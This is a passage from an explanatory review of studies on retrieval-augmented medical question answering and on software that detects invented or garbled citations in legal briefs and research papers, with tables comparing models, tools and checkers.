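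Irrelevant passages can also lead to false statements. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and had not examined which dose was safest.

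Omissions are harder for a reader to notice, because an answer that leaves out a contraindication can still be fluent, well referenced and correct in everything it includes.

### A repaired pipeline

Kim and colleagues then changed the pipeline in two ways. They had the model first answer the question without retrieval, then used its reasoning and answer as the search query, so that a case describing only symptoms produces a query that names a suspected disease. They also trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements to filter irrelevant passages out of the top 256 results. If the filter rejected all of them, the model answered without any passages.

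Basing a search on the model's own reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. In one child's case, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus B19, so the search focused on parvovirus and did not find evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

The researchers tested nine models on 2,374 questions from five public medical benchmarks. The table lists them from least to most accurate without retrieval.

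| Model | No retrieval | Usual pipeline | Repaired pipeline | Change from no retrieval to repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | +0.5 |
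| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | −1.0 |

The usual retrieval pipeline made six of the nine models less accurate than they were without retrieval. Every model was more accurate with the repaired pipeline than with the usual one. Seven were also more accurate with it than without retrieval, although GPT-4o's gain was small enough to be chance. The two strongest models were most accurate without retrieval, but GPT-5.4's loss of 1.0 point with the repaired pipeline could also be chance.

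The pattern was similar on 1,278 clinical cases published in JAMA journals. The repaired pipeline added 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with the usual pipeline and 84.4% with the repaired one.

The gains shrink for stronger models, only partly because these models have fewer wrong answers to correct. On the benchmarks, the repaired pipeline cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers by about 14%, gpt-oss-120b's by 6% and GPT-4o's by 2%, and it slightly increased GPT-5.4's. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in common collections. The passages then add little, while irrelevant ones can still mislead. The filter may also have limited the strong models' gains, since a model with 8 billion parameters chose the passages given to GPT-5.4.

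The repaired pipeline also helped with real patients' records. On 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale, Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 10.5 percentage points more often with it than without retrieval. But when dermatologists reviewed 40 of these cases, they found that the model's list of possible diagnoses missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of them, the same number as without retrieval.

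If the trend continues beyond GPT-5.4, attaching textbook passages to every question will not make current models, such as the newer GPT-6 models, more accurate and may make them slightly worse. Kim and colleagues tested only pipelines that search once for every question, so this conclusion may not extend to chatbots that decide when to search and search again if the first results are poor.

### Smaller models do not always gain

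Retrieval helped the two Llama models, but other tests show that it doesn't help every small model. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. Across four search methods and four text collections, retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions fell from 82.8% without retrieval to 80.9% with PubMed abstracts and 77.3% with HealthCareMagic, a collection of doctors' replies to patients.

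The main exception was BioASQ, a set of expert questions based on PubMed articles. Retrieving from PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 21.65 to 27.43. Retrieval helped most when the collection contained the literature behind the questions.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence. The study's automatic scores cannot establish this, because a correct answer may share few words with the reference answer. In Kim and colleagues' test, the search results often lacked the needed evidence.

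Retrieval's benefit also depends on the type of question. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of improving a 4-billion-parameter model on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Switching to a version trained on medical material raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while retrieving textbook passages brought no significant gain. Such questions usually require combining several findings, which a single passage rarely does.

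### Which sources the search may use

Better sources can improve answers even when the model stays the same. In March 2025, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They asked 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, four times each. In one condition the models could search the whole web, and in the other only the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them.

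| Perplexity model | Correct answers, whole web | Correct answers, neurology sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians that searches medical literature, scored 82%. Restricting the Perplexity models to a simple list of permitted sites therefore made them more accurate than letting them choose their own sources.

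The test favoured the restricted search, however, because the permitted sites belonged to the organisation whose guidelines supplied the questions. A doctor treating a patient may not know in advance which website has the answer. The share of answers rated plainly wrong hardly changed for the two stronger models, so most of their gain came from turning partly inaccurate answers into correct ones. Masanneck and colleagues did not test the models without retrieval, so their results show that good sources work better than mixed ones but not whether retrieval itself helps.

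Source quality mattered less for the more capable models here too. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating if they cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, and twice the odds if they cited the academy or its journals. Neither kind of source significantly affected the ratings of Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's answers.

Other researchers have studied which websites AI tools cite on health questions. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) collected 11,944 citations from Google's and Baidu's AI summaries and sorted them by whether they came from the relevant country or from an international body such as the World Health Organization. *Sources of Truth* (2026) classified citations about mental health into nine types, including government agencies, academic journals and commercial health sites. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined ChatGPT's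 sources, which included professional bodies such as the American Psychiatric Association.

These audits can show that a tool relies on commercial or foreign websites. They provide little evidence about errors in the answers, because a government website may host an outdated page and a commercial website may report a guideline correctly.

### Real sources and safe answers

A comparison of advice on hypospadias shows that citing a real reference does little to guarantee sound advice. Hypospadias is a birth defect in which the opening of the urethra is on the underside of the penis, and surgery is the only treatment. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the free versions of five tools in April 2025 to answer ten questions that mattered most to parents. Two reviewers looked up every citation,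 and eight clinicians independently flagged unsafe advice.

| Tool | Citations | Verifiable | Fabricated | Severe safety flags | All safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40 | 8% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 10% | 33% | 0 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 15% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0% | 24% | 2 | 20 |

Most of the other citations were general mentions of guidelines that did not identify a particular document.

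All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable, yet both the experts and the parents ranked its answers last. One answer recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, against European guidelines. Another, about a child who has trouble urinating after the operation, listed possible causes in academic language and did not tell the parents to seek urgent help, though the problem can be an emergency. DeepSeek invented a third of its citations but received no severe flags.

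The safety ranking depends on only five answers, which received all nine severe flags. Three of them came from OpenEvidence, which also writes for clinicians, and this probably lowered its scores on advice meant for parents. Kang and colleagues compared different products, so they could not isolate the effect of retrieval. Still, an organisation that judged these tools by their references alone would have chosen the one with the largest number of severe flags.

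In this study, the reviewers counted a citation as verifiable if they could find it. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they did not test whether the source supported the answer.

Two larger comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models reached opposite conclusions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. OpenEvidence won more comparisons than it lost on every measure, by 25 points for accuracy and 39 for source quality.

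The physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations, so they could only guess at source quality from the text. They took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which left little time to check anything. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company, got similar results from physicians without an OpenEvidence account, though the margin was smaller.

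*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on the opposing study, in which researchers at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical tool. Twelve physicians graded the answers to 100 real clinical questions, and AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their work. The two studies used different questions, graders and model versions, and neither compared a model with and without retrieval.

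### New drugs, local protocols and sources a clinician can open

No model can have learned about a drug approved after its training, a hospital's internal protocol or a patient's latest test results. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. They also point out that public benchmarks rarely require such information, so GPT-5.4's losses do not show that retrieval would fail to help when it is needed.

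Existing tools may suit medical practice in some countries better than in others. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched guidelines for managing the conditions better than searches from elsewhere. The study included only 80 evaluations, so this is an early sign that the tool may serve American doctors better. It did not test whether adding local guidelines would close the gap.

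In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) describes a tool built around the needs of nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs on an Android phone without an internet connection and searches 87 documents, including international guidelines and national standards from Zanzibar and Tanzania. Each passage comes with its document name and page number, so a nurse can check a cited rule, such as withholding magnesium sulphate if a patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute.

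The search performed nearly as well as much larger systems, but the passages it retrieved did not improve the small model's answers on average, and they made larger models' answers worse. Answers were specific enough to act on when the collection held the right passage, but otherwise became vague. AI models graded these answers, and a planned field test did not take place.

Being able to open a cited source helps a clinician only if the source is relevant. Experts reviewed the repaired pipeline, running Llama-3.1-8B, on 27 of the JAMA cases and judged 36.3% of the passages it cited irrelevant.

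## Can software catch invented or garbled citations?

Software catches most citations to sources that do not exist, but it also flags many real ones. In the most detailed legal test, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 with access to a free legal database caught every invented case and every case name that did not match its reference number. It caught about half of the wrong page numbers, and roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms. These errors occurred partly because the databases lack some cases and many page numbers.

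### How a citation checker works

A checker first finds the citations in a document and splits each one into parts. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the parts are the case name, the volume (997), the series (F.2d, the Federal Reporter's second series), the first page (762), the pincite (767), the court and the year. Ordinary pattern-matching software can do this because the order and abbreviations are standard. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the developers of one such program, Eyecite, analysed more than 50 million citations and believe it can read any American case citation.

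The checker then looks up the volume, series and first page in a database. CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions run by the non-profit Free Law Project, accepts about 50 pages of text at once. It matches good citations to opinions and marks the others as invalid or ambiguous. The project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) reported that the service covered nearly ten million citations at launch, and it now covers about 18 million.

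If the lookup finds an opinion, the checker compares its name, court and year with those in the citation. Names rarely match letter for letter, so software often uses a similarity score:

similarity = 2 × M / T

M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two names, and T is the total number of characters in both. A common threshold for a match is 0.90. One brief cited "Gieg v. DRR, Inc." when the company was DDR, and the two versions score 0.94, so the misspelling passes. "FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County" is a correct short form of a name that begins "Fraternal Order of Police", but the two score only 0.79. A checker therefore also needs rules for abbreviations, or a person to review borderline matches.

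To check a pincite, the software must also find the quoted or described passage on the right page of the opinion.

If the lookup finds nothing, a fixed checker reports the citation as invalid or unresolved. An agent, which is a language model that chooses its own next search, can look elsewhere. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a brief cited "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two short quotations. Looking up page 608 returned nothing because that page is in the middle of the opinion. The GPT-5 agent tried page 599, found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and confirmed both quotations. CourtListener's copy had no page markers, so the agent searched the web for one that had them. The agent could not fully confirm the cited pages, but it did not flag them as wrong.

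### What the checkers have to catch

In the test of free ChatGPT models described in the opening section, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were false. Liu and colleagues prompted the models for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations, such as an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees. They did not check whether the real cases supported the text that cited them, so the true error rates are probably higher.

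Newer models also make checking harder in ways the rates do not measure. They put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for a GPT-4o model. Free databases are more likely to lack obscure cases, which makes it harder for a checker to tell a real case from an invented one.

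### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test citation checkers. It consists of 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error. They took 1,000 of the texts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors of the five types described earlier. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and only 42 of those are correct.

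The researchers tested the models on 390 of the texts, with and without searches. The agents could look up citations, search CourtListener and the web, and open and search opinions, for up to 30 steps per text. Each kept a list of citations, quotations and holdings and marked every item correct, hallucinated or pending. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, ran separately with its own software and similar search tools.

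| Model | Precision, with searches | Recall, with searches | Precision, without | Recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 35.1% |

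For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 with searches caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code caught about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. A law clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer making a last check before filing might prefer GPT-5, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors. The two systems differed in both model and software, so the test does not show which difference made Claude Code more precise. Newer models have since replaced both.

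Searching raised recall for all five models tested with and without it, but lowered precision for three. Even the best precision would be lower in ordinary documents, where errors are much rarer than in this test.

The agents found some types of error far more easily than others:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
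| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

Claude Code caught 93.5% of the invented cases and 83.8% of the mismatched names. GPT-5 did best on the last three types partly because it spent more of its steps searching inside opinions. Qwen3-8B used nearly half of its steps to look up citations and rarely read the opinions it found.

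The perfect scores for invented cases may overstate performance. The researchers built these citations from reporter series that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a model could spot some of them from the abbreviation alone. An invented unpublished decision with a plausible Westlaw number would be harder to catch, because searches of CourtListener often miss the real ones too.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276, and another misspelled the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe* as *Plyer v. Doe*. The researchers identified these mistakes when they reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms. They then corrected the answer key, which may have raised GPT-5's score slightly.

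### Why the agents failed

The test texts contained 132 real citations that looked false because CourtListener had no record of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

The better agents looked for other evidence. When CourtListener could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision with the Westlaw number 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 found a federal court document online that cited it. Overall, GPT-5 used other sources to confirm 40 of the 132 citations and left 33 undecided. Claude Code searched for the opinion by its content, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its Westlaw number is right.

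Relying on a later document is also risky. Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and an agent that accepts any filing as proof could confirm an invented citation because another filing repeats it. A citation in a judge's opinion is better evidence, but judges have also used language models to write documents.

Cases missing from CourtListener explain only a small part of the false alarms. GPT-5 raised roughly 400 false alarms, assuming the 390 test texts contained their share of the errors (about 330), but it flagged only 33 of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked. Even several warnings for each of those citations would leave most of the false alarms unexplained. Many of the rest may come from wrong judgements about what a case decided, but the researchers could not calculate precision for each type of error because the agents did not label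 the type they suspected.

The agents also missed real errors because they ran out of steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, and running out of steps caused 36.7% of its misses. It often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed. In 8.2% of the texts, it searched an opinion again with slightly different words after finding what it needed, and sometimes then treated a quotation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

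Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before checking every citation or giving the answer in the wrong format. Claude Code repeated only 7.4% of its searches, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener failed because it guessed the commands instead of looking them up.

These problems are likely to be worse in full documents. The test texts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Software could check such a brief one passage at a time, but this would take thousands of searches at GPT-5's average of 15.3 steps per text.

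### Access to case law

Even a perfect model cannot verify a page number if no copy of the opinion available to it shows page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, commercial publishers add the official page numbers, which appear only on Westlaw and LexisNexis. CourtListener also lacked about 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs the researchers collected (2,854 of 27,949).

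American court opinions are in the public domain, but reading them can be expensive. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. These costs most burden people without a lawyer, who are also the most likely to rely on a chatbot.

Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But in May 2026 Liu and colleagues noted that CanLII did not allow automated agents, so free citation-checking software could not use it. CourtListener does allow agents, and in the same month *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) announced a free connection that lets Claude and others search it directly. This makes checking easier but does not add the missing cases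 or page numbers.

Liu and colleagues blamed GPT-5's trouble with page numbers on poor access to information, not on the model, but their results suggest that both matter. With the same databases, GPT-5 caught 52.8% of wrong pages and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 18.9%. GPT-5's figure was 18.2% in the May announcement, which preceded the current version of the study. Testing the same agent with CourtListener and then with Westlaw would show how much access alone matters, but the researchers did not have the agents search Westlaw.

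### When one database has no record

Academic reference checkers have the same difficulty with missing records. *HALLMARK* tested them on 2,526 real and false references, mostly from computer science. The simplest checker only tested whether a reference's DOI, an article's permanent identifier, led anywhere. It flagged 4.3% of the real references but caught only 21.8% of the false ones. Many false references have no DOI or one that belongs to another article.

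Language models caught more false references when they could search databases, but their false alarms could also increase greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references when it relied on memory alone and 43.1% when it could run up to five searches. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, although no single database has every paper.

That habit can cause many false alarms. Suppose each of three databases lacks 10% of real papers, independently of the others. A checker that flags a paper missing from any one of them will wrongly flag 27% of real papers (1 − 0.9^3). If it flags only papers missing from all three, it will wrongly flag 0.1% (0.1^3). An invented paper should be missing from all three, so the stricter rule would still catch it. In practice the gaps overlap, especially for recent papers, so the benefit is smaller.

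The best results came from combining a fixed lookup with an agent. A program called bibtex-updater first checked every reference against databases, and the agent investigated only those the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, this caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat these figures as the best that such a design could achieve. LePhantomCite did not include a two-stage checker.

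*CiteAudit* (2026), another test of reference checkers, notes that existing tools often fail when a reference departs from a standard format. Organisers of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 used an automated checker on submissions and also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

### References in medicine

Medical references are easier to look up than American case law because PubMed and other free indexes cover most of the literature, so researchers have been able to check model-generated references in large numbers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Software looked up each title in four indexes, and people reviewed the near matches.

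In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models, also with web search off, for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain conditions. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked for references on bone and joint treatments. They left web search available but did not record when ChatGPT used it.

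| Study and model | Web search | Fabricated | Correct in every detail checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues: all 26 models | Off | 55.4% | 14.9% |
| Topaz and colleagues: five models released in 2026 | Off | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi: DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 8% | 77% |
| Seifi and Seyfi: GPT-5.3 | Off | 27% | 31% |
| Seifi and Seyfi: Grok-4 | Off | 50% | 27% |
| Bernstein and colleagues: ChatGPT-5 | Available | 7.1% | 49.3% |

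The studies set different tasks and checked different details, so the table cannot show how much web search helps. The number of references requested may also matter. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references on heart disease when researchers asked for ten or fewer. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh reference in a list.

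Many of the errors were in references to real papers. When a model in the study by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the full author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the others. A checker that compares only the title, year and first author would accept these references.

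Checking identifiers alone is not enough either. One model gave the exact title of a study on heart and fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Software that checked only the title, or only whether the number exists, would miss the error. Seifi and Seyfi found that 3 of 85 fabricated references had an identifier that led to a real publication.

Researchers can also mistake gaps in an index for fabrication. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as hallucinated if PubMed did not list it, so their 7.1% may include real papers. Topaz and colleagues searched more widely and found 548 real works from outside biomedicine in OpenAlex, a general index of research.

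Software may be unable to check a reference that has no identifier, such as a DOI. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* examined 500 answers about orthodontics and found that 364 contained at least one citation that the software could not assess. Counting such citations as hallucinations raised the share of answers with an error from 74.2% to 89.8%. The software did better when a DOI was available. Researchers manually checked 143 DOIs from answers with no verified citation and confirmed the software's result that none existed.

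The same gap affects the largest check of published papers. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and other researchers used software to verify 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that were probably fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. But Practical Neurology points out that the researchers left out references without PubMed identifiers and estimated the software's precision but not its recall.

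The software may have missed many fakes. Of the fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi examined, 54.1% had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the others. If published fakes are similar, the software did not check about half of them.

### Commercial checkers

Companies now sell many citation checkers to lawyers, but there is little independent evidence of how well they work. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* describes seven, including Clearbrief, CiteSentinel and GroundTruth, but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. Liu and colleagues found no earlier benchmark for checking legal citations, and they did not test these products.

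The best available evidence on citation-checking software is usually a demonstration. BriefCatch, which sells editing software for lawyers, says its RealityCheck tool first compares citations with legal databases without using AI, then uses a language model to check the quotations and whether each case supports the statement it is cited for. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* describes running the tool on a brief whose authors had already admitted that it contained hallucinations. The tool found problems, but a trial on one faulty brief cannot show how many errors it misses in others or how often it wrongly flags real citations.

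LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports a similar trial of another product. CiteCheck AI caught the fake cases and also flagged citations in an unusual style. It does not check statutes, regulations or articles, so it would be little help to a compliance officer whose work depends on regulations. Black notes that it relies on public databases such as CourtListener, so it probably has the same gaps.

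CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law. To find out, lawyers use a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), the software company Filevine now offers a citator together with a hallucination checker. Filevine says its citator can assess the passage a lawyer wants to use, while others apply their warnings to the whole opinion. If it works as described, it would help with cases that courts have overruled on only one point.

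Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite to test checkers before buying them. An agency that did so should also add genuine citations from its own files, including unpublished decisions, to find out how many false alarms its staff would have to investigate.

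## Can software tell whether a source supports the claim, and repair the answer?

Software can usually tell whether a source supports a claim if it receives the right text. In a 2026 legal test, the best model labelled 97% of claims correctly when it had the full court opinion. Software does worse when it must find the evidence itself or decide whether one particular page supports the claim. It can also rewrite the claims it rejects, and with most models this improves more answers than it harms. But in the most detailed medical test of such repairs, the software missed about half of the false claims outside the question set used to tune it.

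### From an answer to a verdict

The software splits an answer into claims, finds the relevant passage of the source for each one, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found. A language model usually does the splitting and the labelling.

The software has to split sentences into separate claims because a source may support only part of a sentence. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* gives the example of a sentence stating that, among people with two copies of a gene variant that causes iron overload, 28.4% of the men and 1.2% of the women have a documented disease as a result. A source might confirm only the figure for men, so the software splits the sentence into two claims. In a test, GPT-4 split 72 answers into 330 claims. A doctor found all 330 in the original text, and only six others that GPT-4 had left out.

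However, there is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) compared GPT-4o with pharmacists. The pharmacists found 16 claims in an answer, and GPT-4o found 13. The same number of errors would therefore give a different error rate per claim.

A short New York opinion described in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) shows how the labels work in law. The defendant was convicted under section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Suppose a brief cites the opinion as a case in which the court upheld a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion contains the words "Order affirmed", so the claim about the outcome is supported. If the brief had reported a reversal, the claim would be contradicted. The opinion identifies the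 crime only by section number, so a checker restricted to the opinion must label the brief's description of the crime "not found", even though it accurately summarizes the statute. The brief's author could solve this problem by also citing the statute.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting in week 12, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation supports the advice, the dose and the purpose but does not mention week 12, so the sentence is only partially supported. Software can search the rest of the guideline for the starting week and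 then either add a second quotation or remove the detail.

### How partial support changes the score

Treating partially supported claims differently can change a model's score more than replacing the model would. Zhang and colleagues counted a claim as fully supported only if its quotations covered every detail. They then used software to search for any missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read.

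| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 scored poorly in the middle column mainly because its quotations were too short. Of the 401 quoted claims without full support, 347 added a detail that the quotation lacked, as in the aspirin example. Another 40 made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, 9 applied a recommendation to a wider group of patients, and 5 presented an association as a cause. None contradicted its quotation. Claude Opus 5's longer sentences explain part of the gap with GPT-5.4, but it also scored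 lower on sentences of similar length.

The middle column is relevant to a clinician who wants to verify an answer at a glance, and the last column to someone who wants to know whether the model invented things. Neither column measures whether the advice is right, since a guideline can be out of date.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the sources supported the claims. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the model's judgments, and they agreed with the model about as well as with each other (0.86 and 0.81 with the model, 0.85 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement).

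In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 medical claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. A developer could therefore accurately report from the same labels that 53% of the claims were directly supported or that 99% were not contradicted. Some of the claims without direct support in the abstracts may have support in the full papers, which GPT-4.1 did not read.

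### Legal claims and the whole opinion

Demir and Canbaz built PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals issued in 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to state what the case decided. The researchers selected 180 real examples from briefs and had a language model write 849 similar claims that the decisions support. The model then altered the supported claims to produce 1,698 that the decisions contradict and 849 whose content does not appear in the decisions.

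Some of the contradicted claims reverse the outcome or change a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". Others swap one name for another or attribute the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. The not-found claims add a plausible detail, mention a precedent the court did not cite, or state that the court declined to address an argument the opinion never discusses.

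Seven models received the full decision and one claim at a time. The most serious mistake is labeling an unsupported claim as supported, because a lawyer would then have no reason to look at it again.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed as supported | Not-found claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
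| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

The researchers combine the last two columns into a false entailment rate, the probability that the model answers "supported" when the correct label is one of the other two. PARCEL has twice as many contradicted claims (C) as not-found ones (N), so the combined rate is:

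false entailment rate = (2 × rate for C + rate for N) / 3

For GLM-4.7 this gives 4.0%, close to Gemini 3 Flash's 3.5%, although GLM-4.7 passed more than twice as many of the not-found claims. The rate for not-found claims is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues and *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* both found that outright contradictions were rare and missing details were common. Both tests concerned medicine, however.

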